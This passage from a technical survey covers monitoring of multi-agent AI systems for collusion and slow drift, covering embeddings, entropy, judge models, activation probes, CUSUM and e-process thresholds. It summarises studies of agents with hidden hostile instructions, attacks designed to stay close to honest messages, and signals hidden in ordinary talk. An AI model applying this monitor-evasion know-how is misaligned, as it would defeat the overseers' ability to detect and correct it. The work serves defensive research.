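The limit rises if the monitor has more than the message. With the delivery records, it can check whether there was a late delivery to mention. It can also exceed the limit by using the writing model's token probabilities and activations, because these depend on the private instructions and documents in the agent's context. If the monitor instead runs its own model over the finished text, that model's probabilities and activations are computed only from the text, so the limit still applies.

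Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tried to measure how much evidence of collusion a text monitor can get from agents' messages. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some members had private instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. In 57% of those runs, none of these members argued for that option in public before the vote. A classifier that knew which option each public message supported caught only 5% of the collusion attempts, with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of the runs without collusion.

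This classifier sets an upper bound only for monitors that look at stated positions, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a bound for any reader of the public record. At the same false-alarm rate, a simple word-count classifier caught 20% of the attempts and the best language-model judge caught 25%, so the wording contained some evidence that the positions did not. Every text monitor in the test still missed at least three quarters of the attempts.

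### Embedding distance

A monitor that has only the text can convert each message to an embedding vector and measure how far it lies from a reference, such as the average honest message, the source documents or the other agents' messages in the same round. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Embeddings respond strongly to what a message is about. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) splits documents into topics by turning each sentence into a vector and finding the points where the distribution of the vectors changes. The method needs the whole document at once, so it can't raise an alarm as messages arrive. But its success suggests that a detector based on embeddings would react when a team moves on to a new task. Such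 a detector may react less when summaries of a supplier slowly become slanted, because the topic stays the same.

Whether a message is true affects its embedding much less than its subject or style does. If a summary reports that A delivered 93% of its orders on time instead of 83%, the subject, the style and nearly all the words stay the same. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested an embedding-based detector on answers that a model gives from retrieved documents, with the threshold set to catch about 95% of false answers. The detector flagged no correct answers when the false ones were taken from other questions, but it flagged every correct answer when the false ones were plausible errors written by ChatGPT. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better.

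Sinha's main score combined embedding distance with a word-level match and an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It averaged 0.332 for ChatGPT's false answers and 0.302 for the correct ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, that gap would provide about 0.03 units of evidence per answer.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports better results on the same ChatGPT benchmark. The correct answer was closer to the question than the false answer was in 88–97% of pairs. For 212 questions with false answers written by people, the rate fell to 69–78%, compared with 50% for guessing. An entailment model scored 57.5%. Comparing two answers to the same question is an easier task because both answers share a topic. A monitor has no correct version of each message to compare it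 with, so it must apply one threshold to messages on many topics, as Sinha's detector did.

### Token entropy and confidence

A language model writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* in its vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

is low when one continuation dominates and high when many are plausible. A monitor can average the entropy over a whole message or over its most uncertain tokens. A related score, perplexity, measures how improbable the model found the tokens that actually appeared. Both require token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return and others don't.

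A false statement can be easy to predict. *The Energy of Falsehood* (2026) calls this the "fluency trap" and gives the example of a claim that the Roman Empire fell in 2020, which may have low perplexity because it follows ordinary English syntax. Perplexity is even less likely to reveal a misleading supplier summary, because an agent that leaves out a late delivery may write only true sentences, and an agent working from falsified records may report them with full confidence.

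Entropy is more useful when an attack disturbs the wording itself. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses CUSUM to look for adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an optimization program adds to a request so that a model will comply with something it would normally refuse. The detector records the entropy at each token as the model processes the request, subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), and divides by a robust estimate of the spread. CUSUM's update then uses this value, minus an allowance, in place of the log-likelihood ratio.

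The test set had 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that overall perplexity could not separate the two groups. The main measure of a score's quality here is AUROC, the chance that a random hostile item gets a more suspicious score than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On the six models tested, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, overall perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, and the entropy CUSUM had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91.

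Much of the gain came from adding up evidence across tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared CUSUM, which does this, with a rule applied to one token at a time. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 when the signal was entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.87 when it was the improbability of each token.

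The main experiments set the allowance to zero. This can work for a prompt, which soon ends, but would cause frequent false alarms on an endless stream of messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also note that entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and that neighboring tokens depend on each other, so CUSUM's optimality guarantees don't apply. A suffix is a sudden change within one prompt, whereas slow drift is spread over many messages that may all be ordinary prose.

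### Hostile messages that resemble honest ones

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested embeddings and confidence against attackers who deliberately keep their messages close to honest ones. In their simulations, agents answer a question over several rounds, reading their neighbors' latest messages each time, and the group's final answer is usually the majority answer. Some agents are attackers who push a chosen wrong answer.

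Zhang and colleagues begin with a theorem about defenses that accept or reject each message by its embedding. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a message with embedding *x*, and suppose the defense accepts the message if *s*(*x*) is at least zero. Suppose also that every honest message scores at least *b*, and that moving an embedding by a distance *r* changes its score by at most *Lr*. The defense must then accept every message whose embedding lies within *b*/*L* of an honest one. To see why, take a hostile embedding *x* at a distance *r* ≤ *b*/*L* from an honest embedding *x*₀:

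*s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*x*₀) − *Lr* ≥ *b* − *L*(*b*/*L*) = 0.

For example, if *b* = 2 and *L* = 10, the classifier accepts any message within 0.2 of an honest one. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on blatant attacks makes this region too wide, because a classifier can then score honest messages far above zero without learning a tight boundary around them. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because the region's width depends on the ratio *b*/*L*, and doubling every score doubles both *b* and *L*.

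The theorem also applies only to decisions about single messages. Hostile messages inside the accepted region may still score slightly lower than honest ones on average, and CUSUM could add up that difference.

The study uses three attacks that all keep hostile messages within a set distance of the honest ones. Slow Drift also limits how far each hostile message may move from the attacker's previous one. Benign Wrapper limits the length of the hostile part of the message. Chaos Seeding is meant to make honest agents disagree, which spreads out their embeddings. For comparison, the study includes an "obvious" attacker that argues openly for the wrong answer. The table gives average cosine distances.

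| Pair of messages | Obvious | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest, one hostile | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| Two honest messages that agree | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
| Two honest messages that disagree | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.239 |

Under Benign Wrapper and Chaos Seeding, a hostile message is closer to an honest one than two disagreeing honest messages are to each other. Under Slow Drift, it is only slightly farther away. A defense that removes outliers therefore risks excluding agents that honestly disagree.

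Zhang and colleagues compared their own defense with two existing ones, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, which apply graph models to message embeddings. The new defense estimates a message's confidence from the entropy of its most uncertain tokens. It then either blocks low-confidence messages or labels each message with its confidence so that receiving agents can discount it. The next table shows the agents' accuracy as a group, in percent, on the multiple-choice test MMLU when running LLaMA-3.1-8B.

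| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow Drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

GUARDIAN did worse than no defense against all three attacks that stay close to honest messages, and G-Safeguard did worse than no defense against Benign Wrapper. Confidence worked well against Slow Drift, but the group still lost 19 points under Benign Wrapper, and against Chaos Seeding confidence was only slightly better than G-Safeguard.

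The other two models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini, lost less accuracy. Without a defense, the three attacks reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU from 79.0% to an average of 68.1%, compared with a fall from 65.0% to 38.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Embeddings did help in some cases. On grade-school math problems with Qwen3-4B, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under attack from 80.6% to 89.3%, close to the 90.5% achieved using confidence. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger agents might be harder to mislead, but they might also write false messages with less sign of uncertainty.

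Both signals weakened as the discussion went on. The next table shows their quality by round, averaged over the three attacks, before and after removing low-confidence messages.

| Round | Embedding, nothing removed | Confidence, nothing removed | Embedding, with removal | Confidence, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

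Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to honest agents repeating the attacker's false content, so that their messages come to resemble the attacker's. Removing suspect messages early slows this spread. Against the obvious attack, both signals stayed at 0.86 or higher in all three rounds.

The signal faded sooner in denser networks. When each possible link between two agents existed with a probability of 0.1, AUROC first fell below the study's cutoff in round 3, and the attack succeeded in 16% of cases. With a link probability of 0.5, AUROC fell below the cutoff in round 2, and the attack succeeded in 28% of cases. When every agent could read every other agent's messages, AUROC was below the cutoff in the first round, and the attack succeeded in 48% of cases. Adding links lets agents share information faster but leaves the monitor less time to detect an attack.

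### From signal quality to detection delay

AUROC describes how well a score separates single messages. To estimate how long CUSUM would take, it has to be converted into evidence per message. Suppose honest and hostile scores follow bell curves of equal width whose averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. The difference between a random hostile score and a random honest one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

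AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The KL divergence is *d*²/2, as before, which gives

D = [Φ⁻¹(AUROC)]².

Zhang and colleagues don't name the measure behind their round-by-round figures. The following calculations treat these figures as AUROC, because Zhang and colleagues use AUROC in the network experiment and the values are consistent with it. The delays are illustrative and come from the Brownian formulas, with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 messages.

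| AUROC | Gap *d* | Evidence per message | Messages to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 16 |
| 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 63 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 260 |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.0025 | 960 |

In the first round with removal, confidence scored 0.84 and embeddings 0.62. This moderate difference in score corresponds to more than ten times as much evidence per message from confidence. The first-order formula gives a detection delay of about 9 messages for confidence and 99 for embeddings. The more accurate Brownian formulas give 8 and 63.

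Even eight messages is more than an agent sends in a three-round discussion. If nothing is removed, its three messages together provide about 1.1 units of evidence from confidence and less than 0.07 from embeddings, but the alarm threshold in these examples is mostly between 5 and 9. So the monitor would have to follow the same agent through many discussions, and most of the evidence would come from the first round of each.

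The conversion depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. Suppose 76% of hostile messages are indistinguishable from honest ones, while the other 24% score higher than any honest message. AUROC is again 0.62, but the monitor detects the attacker after about four messages, with no false alarms. A defender therefore needs to know the full distribution of scores, especially the rare high ones. Delays would be longer if an agent's successive scores were positively correlated, as they might be when several messages concern the same difficult question.

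### A language model as judge

A second language model can read a message and return a verdict or a probability that something is wrong. It needs only the message's text, but it can also compare that text with other documents. In Sinha's test of whether documents supported an answer, GPT-4o-mini flagged 67% of ChatGPT's false answers and 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have to flag about 78% of correct answers to catch the same share of false ones. A yes-or-no verdict with GPT-4o-mini's error rates provides about 1.2 units of evidence, roughly forty times the estimate for Sinha's combined score.

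Judge models do much worse when the text contains little they can check. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, two judges had an AUROC of 0.97 when they read the discussion together with the votes. Before the vote, when a warning would still have been useful, their AUROC was 0.67.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested a judge on actions that look safe one at a time but add up to a violation, such as reading a confidential file and later emailing an outsider. The data came from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet as it carried out 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. Of the 72 test runs, 38 contained a violation. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, judged each action without seeing the earlier ones. It caught 52.6% of the violating runs and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe ones. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9%,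 but false alarms rose to 47.1%.

With so few runs, the 95% interval for the first judge's detection rate is wide, from 37% to 68%. Taken at face value, its verdict on a whole run provides only about 0.04 units of evidence, and the verdict with more context provides about half as much. The judge also assessed tool use, so the result is only indirect evidence about messages.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor caught 94.7% of violating runs, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe ones. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps, with separate estimates for each type of task.

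This is weaker support for tracking an agent's history than it seems. The monitor uses the same rules that define a violation, and those rules can't detect whether the agent removed the confidential details before sending an email. Violations also depended strongly on the type of task, occurring in all communication runs and 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 3–4% of the others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations in the full data set and flagged 12% of the safe runs, almost exactly matching the monitor.

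A judge is useful against slow drift because a defender can have it score the feared bias directly, for example how strongly a summary favors supplier A. CUSUM can add up these scores to detect drift even if no single summary looks suspicious. A graded score works better than a yes-or-no verdict, which discards the difference between a slight bias and none. However, the scores may also shift if the judge changes.

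### Internal activations

Activation monitors need access to the model's internals, which generally means open-weight models that the company runs itself. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure the cosine distance between the final layer's activations at the last token of a response and the average of those activations over honest responses. They tested this method, AcMAS, on agents with hidden hostile instructions, manipulated tool outputs or poisoned memories. With agents running GPT-OSS-20B, it had an AUROC of 0.976–0.995 and a false-alarm rate of 4–7%.

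Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates hostile from honest examples. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and applied them to simulated blackjack, where one player hid the card count in ordinary table talk. Claude judges could separate these games from honest ones only when they had examples of the hidden signals. For each of the four models tested, the best way of combining the agents' probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, but no single method was best in every case. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents began to collude without being instructed to.

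Mohsin and Rahman found a flaw in earlier tests of activations, which seem by far the best signal in these results. In those tests, every colluding agent had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the instructions, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused. Their version of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had private instructions to coordinate for an honest purpose.

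Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra note that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and ran the probe on the same public messages, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude had an AUROC of 0.73 in this test. In the full setting, it detected 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

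A probe that detects hostile instructions can still be useful against slow drift. If an adversary has given the research agent a standing instruction to favor supplier A, the instruction is present from the first day, even if the first summary is only slightly biased. The agent's activations may therefore change suddenly even though its text changes slowly. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, an alarm based on such a probe caught 93% of collusion attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round that the instructions arrived. It raised false alarms in 0.8% of the runs without collusion.

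The probe also responded when the goal of colluding was in the model's weights and no prompt mentioned it. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies, and the probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.99. But at the threshold set on the original committees, it raised false alarms in 21–28% of the honest runs, so a defender would have to recalibrate the threshold.

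An honest research agent will pass on slight bias in its source documents, so an adversary may not need to give the agent a hostile goal. AcMAS detected poisoned memories, but Xu and colleagues did not compare them with true memories that were equally unusual. They call attacks that gradually shift activations an open challenge.

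## Setting an alarm threshold on noisy text streams

The formulas so far calculate the alarm threshold from the mean time to false alarm γ and assume that scores from honest messages are independent and follow a known bell curve. Message scores rarely meet these assumptions, so a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 10,000 messages may give one in a few hundred. A defender therefore has to tune the threshold on clean messages or use a method that assumes less.

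### Why textbook thresholds fail

The research agent reads many of the same documents every day, so if Monday's summary happens to favor supplier A, Tuesday's probably will too. Chance runs of high scores then last longer, and CUSUM counts them as evidence of an attack. For a CUSUM test on a complete data set, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying the threshold by

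√(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρₕ is the correlation between scores *h* messages apart. In practice, this factor is hard to estimate.

Dependence multiplies the variance of a long sum by the square of the factor. Putting the larger variance into the Brownian formulas gives a rough estimate of the effect on a running CUSUM. For a monitor designed for a shift of 0.5 with a γ of 10,000, the actual mean time to false alarm is about 1,300 messages if neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically with distance. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about 180. Raising the threshold from 7.1 to 18.1 restores the intended γ in the second case, but increases the detection delay from 49 messages to 121.

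Scores may also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur more often than a bell curve predicts. A single-score monitor set to give one false alarm in 10,000 messages under a bell curve gives one in about 410 if honest scores follow a Student *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same spread. CUSUM is less affected because sums even out extreme values, but *Detecting A Single Change-point* found that the same distribution raised CUSUM's false-positive rate too. The effect should be greatest for suspected changes near the ends of the data, where the sum covers only a few scores, and a running monitor always tests for changes near the end of its data. A defender can limit the effect by capping each score's contribution.

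Honest messages score differently on different tasks, so a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for a particular kind of work. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on an agent that used several office applications. One monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. That difference is based on only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks.

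A monitor that checks its evidence after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. If the checks are dependent, the chance after ten can be as low as 5% or as high as 50%. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard significance test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

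### Calibrating on clean messages

The most direct way to calibrate a threshold is to run the detector over a long stream of clean messages, restart it after each alarm, and divide the number of messages by the number of alarms. The defender then adjusts the threshold until this ratio matches the desired γ. This method accounts for dependence and heavy tails without a formula for either, but the clean stream has to be much longer than γ.

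With less data, the defender can resample using the block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive scores because drawing single scores at random would destroy the dependence between neighbors. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) applies this method to sunspot counts, which are strongly correlated over time. The procedure joins randomly drawn blocks into artificial clean streams, runs CUSUM on them, and searches for the threshold that gives the desired mean time to false alarm. Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but very long blocks leave too few distinct pieces to represent the average and spread of the scores well.

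An alternative is to fit a standard time-series model and calculate the threshold from it. In simulations, *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) found that this gave more accurate thresholds than the block bootstrap when the model fitted, but less accurate ones when the dependence was too complex for the model. The dependence between an agent's messages probably doesn't follow a simple model, which favors the bootstrap. However, resampling can't produce patterns that the clean data lack, so if the company's records contain no supply shortage, none of the artificial streams will contain one.

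Calibration also has to allow for error in the estimated baseline. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM that would give a false alarm every 100 observations if the honest average were known exactly. When they estimated the average from past data, the actual time to a false alarm varied substantially, even with 1,000 past observations.

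The next table shows the problem for an intended γ of 10,000, using the Brownian formulas and assuming independent scores with a known spread. In each case, the actual mean time to false alarm has a one in ten chance of being shorter than the value shown.

| Clean scores used for the baseline | CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 | CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 940 | 430 |
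| 1,000 | 4,400 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 7,700 | 5,700 |

A monitor designed for slow drift needs more clean data to estimate its baseline, because its allowance is smaller and the same error uses up a larger share of it. It needs even more if the scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, 1,000 scores estimate the average only about as well as 330 independent ones.

Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy is to resample the clean data many times, repeat the calibration on each sample, and measure how far the resulting thresholds tend to be off. The defender then raises the threshold enough that the intended γ holds with, say, 90% probability. Gandy and Kvaløy report that this adds only a modest detection delay. Choosing a threshold that gives the intended γ on average over all possible baselines would not help, because a few baselines with extremely long times to false alarm dominate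 that average. Correcting for them lowers the threshold, which makes short times to false alarm more common.

The defender may also want to confirm the false-alarm rate on fresh data. If false alarms arrive at random at a constant rate, and a clean stream produces none, the defender can be 95% confident that γ is at least about a third of the stream's length. Confirming a γ of at least 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean messages without an alarm.

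### Betting against an honest agent

An e-process gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on when or how often the defender looks. The idea comes from betting. Suppose an honest research agent lists supplier A first in half of its summaries. A bettor starts with $1 and each day bets 20% of the current capital, at even odds, that A will come first. The capital is multiplied by 1.2 when A comes first and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If A comes first on the first three days and second on the fourth, the bettor has 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8, or about $1.38.

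Against an honest agent this bet is fair, so on average the capital stays at one dollar however the bettor decides when to stop. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching $20. If that happened in more than one in twenty honest streams, the average capital at stopping would exceed one dollar, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality. For a running value *E*ₙ that starts at 1 and an honest agent,

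P(*E*ₙ ≥ 1/α for some *n*) ≤ α.

An e-process is a nonnegative running score whose expected value under an honest agent is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, even if the messages influence when it stops. If the alarm threshold is 20, an honest agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

The guarantee holds even if the messages depend on each other, as long as the chance that an honest agent lists A first on any day, given everything that happened before, is at most one half. If honest summaries list A first 60% of the time during a price promotion, the bet is no longer fair and the guarantee fails.

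If a compromised agent lists A first 60% of the time, the factors 1.2 and 0.8 are exactly the likelihood ratios, 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proves that betting with the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of the capital grow fastest on average. Here that average growth is about 0.02 per message, so a bet that starts when the attack starts reaches $20 after about 150 messages.

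### Ever raising a false alarm, or raising one on average

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas γ controls the average time between false alarms. A monitor with a γ of 1,000 days has about a 31% chance of raising a false alarm in its first year and a 97% chance in its first ten. An e-process with a threshold of 20 has at most a 5% chance of raising one over any period.

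The stronger guarantee slows detection on a long stream. While the agent is honest, the bettor's capital shrinks, typically to around a billionth of a dollar after 1,000 messages. If the agent then starts to drift, the capital has to grow back before it can trigger the alarm. The same delay affects a running total of evidence without CUSUM's reset.

Betting has its own version of the reset. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet at every message and add up the capital of all of them. By the time *T* of the alarm, the bettor has put in *T* dollars, so under an honest agent the average total at the alarm can't exceed the average of *T*. If the alarm comes when the total reaches γ, then

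γ ≤ E[total at the alarm] ≤ E[*T*].

The mean time to false alarm is therefore at least γ. When the bets use likelihood ratios, the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that resetting the bets instead gives a counterpart of CUSUM.

To keep the stronger guarantee, the bettor must divide the original dollar among all future starting times, for example by giving the bet that starts at message *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares add up to one dollar, but later bets start with very little. In the example, an attack starting at message 1,000 would take about 830 messages to detect, and one starting at message 100,000 would take about 1,290. If the bettor instead gets a new dollar for every message and γ is 10,000, detection takes about 460 messages whenever the attack starts. For an agent that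 runs for years, controlling the average time between false alarms is usually the better choice.

E-detectors also work without a known distribution. Shin and colleagues monitored the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was −1 or worse before it improved. With a γ of 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. E-detectors are the first methods with a proven mean time to false alarm for many problems of this kind, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A defender could treat message scores the same way, by capping them and stating the highest average tilt an honest agent could have.

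### E-valuator and its calibrated threshold

E-valuator, a method from Sadhuka and colleagues, applies e-processes to single runs of an agent. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after each step. E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step on past runs with known outcomes, then converts the classifier's output into an estimated likelihood ratio between failed and successful runs. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would keep the chance of a false alarm in a successful run below α.

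Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data. They record the highest value that the ratio reaches in each successful calibration run and choose a threshold near the top of these maxima. With probability 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate per run is then at most α. The number *n* of successful calibration runs must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

If α and δ are both 5%, this gives 59 runs. With fewer, the method raises no alarms, because all *n* maxima might fall below the true 95% point, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. A false-alarm rate of 1% would require 299 runs.

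In one test on questions that need several facts from different documents, Sadhuka and colleagues set a loose false-alarm limit of 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 31% of successful ones. Alarms based directly on the verifier's scores caught 84% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 60% of successful ones. Calibrating a threshold on the verifier's scores, without the likelihood ratio, kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failed runs.

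Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026) compared the 1/α threshold with the calibrated one on math problems. On solutions written by Mistral-7B, the 1/α version exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was set to 5% or 10%, while the calibrated version stayed within it. They also tested a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw score. It flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, well before either version of E-valuator, but caught fewer of them.

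These guarantees apply to each run separately. A 5% false-alarm rate per run means about 50 false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, and the monitor does not carry evidence over from one run to the next. To catch slow drift, the company could treat each quarter's summaries as one run, but collecting 59 clean quarters would take almost 15 years.

### Thresholds on real streams

Calibration assumes that the clean data resemble what the monitor will see later. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested monitors on 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracked changing budgets, stocks and similar quantities. The dialogues involved no adversary. Question difficulty changed at scheduled points in some dialogues and stayed the same in the stationary ones.

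With the full conversation as input, the models' accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, even in the stationary dialogues, which were supposed to be free of drift. As a result, in most configurations no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to 5%. Şenol removed this decline by replacing the conversation with a verified summary of the current quantities.

Şenol then developed two detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One rule applied CUSUM to average accuracy over the last 20 turns, and the other set a threshold on the logical coherence of the replies. The next table shows how often each rule raised an alarm.

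| Rule and model | Drifting dialogues caught | False alarms in stationary dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy, Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | not reported |
| CUSUM on accuracy, Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | not reported |
| Limit on coherence, Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Limit on coherence, Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

With Llama, the coherence rule fired almost as often on stationary dialogues as on drifting ones. The CUSUM rule did badly partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction caught 14 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama, but it also fired on 3 of 12 stationary ones.

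The streams were also too short. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80%, a single check of a 20-turn average can reliably detect only drops of at least 24 percentage points. If a total false-alarm rate of 5% is divided among 67 checks, the smallest detectable drop is 38 points, but the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduces the limit to 15 points, and CUSUM on pooled dialogues detected every type of scheduled change in both models. However, there were only two pooled stationary streams per model, and one of the four raised a false alarm. Even twelve stationary streams with no alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 22%.

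In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) reports a similar problem with a CUSUM monitor for agent failures in a study of 2,823 agent runs. The monitor predicts measurements of each step, such as its content and the tools used, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest CUSUM values in healthy runs. When the monitor was calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and used on Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama-3.1-8B raised the AUROC to 0.885.

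On an outside collection of agent runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures with a 5% false-alarm budget, about what random alarms would catch. It detected 66–86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five data sets. But no monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps detected slow goal drift, because each step remained predictable from the ones before it.

Gao tested how well probes that read an agent's internal activations could predict whether the agent would carry out instructions planted in tool results in the AgentDojo benchmark. The false-alarm limit applied to whole cases of ten attempts each, so an alarm on any safe attempt counted toward it. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

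Two other monitors had thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20%. Gao had calibrated on 100 independent clean cases, enough to certify with 95% confidence that the rate would be at most 8.9% on similar cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate as high as 18.7%. The test cases must therefore have differed from the calibration cases in some way that affected the monitor, so more calibration data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

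### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC compares individual scores regardless of their order. Shuffling the honest messages would leave AUROC unchanged but could greatly change CUSUM's false-alarm rate, which depends on the correlation between neighboring scores. AUROC also gives the hundredth hostile message as much weight as the first, even though a monitor that reacts only at the hundredth has let 99 through.

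A better test is to set all detectors to the same false-alarm rate and compare their delays. Itkin (2026) did this in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* for hallucinations, passages where a model makes claims its source documents don't support. The detectors read 2,700 generated answers token by token. Itkin set each detector's threshold to give an average of one false alarm per 100 clean tokens.

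| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network had the shortest delay on the onsets it caught, but it missed more onsets than the others. Itkin therefore also calculated average delays that counted each miss as the full remaining length of the answer, and these were 56 to 66 tokens. An average delay means little without the share of attacks caught.

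These results also show why a defender should measure delay directly. Neighboring scores from the recurrent network had a correlation of 0.94. A formula that ignored this correlation predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the standard correction predicted about 126, but the measured delay was 11.5. Itkin explains that the correction applies to long delays, whereas this detector raised its alarms before the correlation between scores had faded.

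### An alarm budget for the supplier monitor

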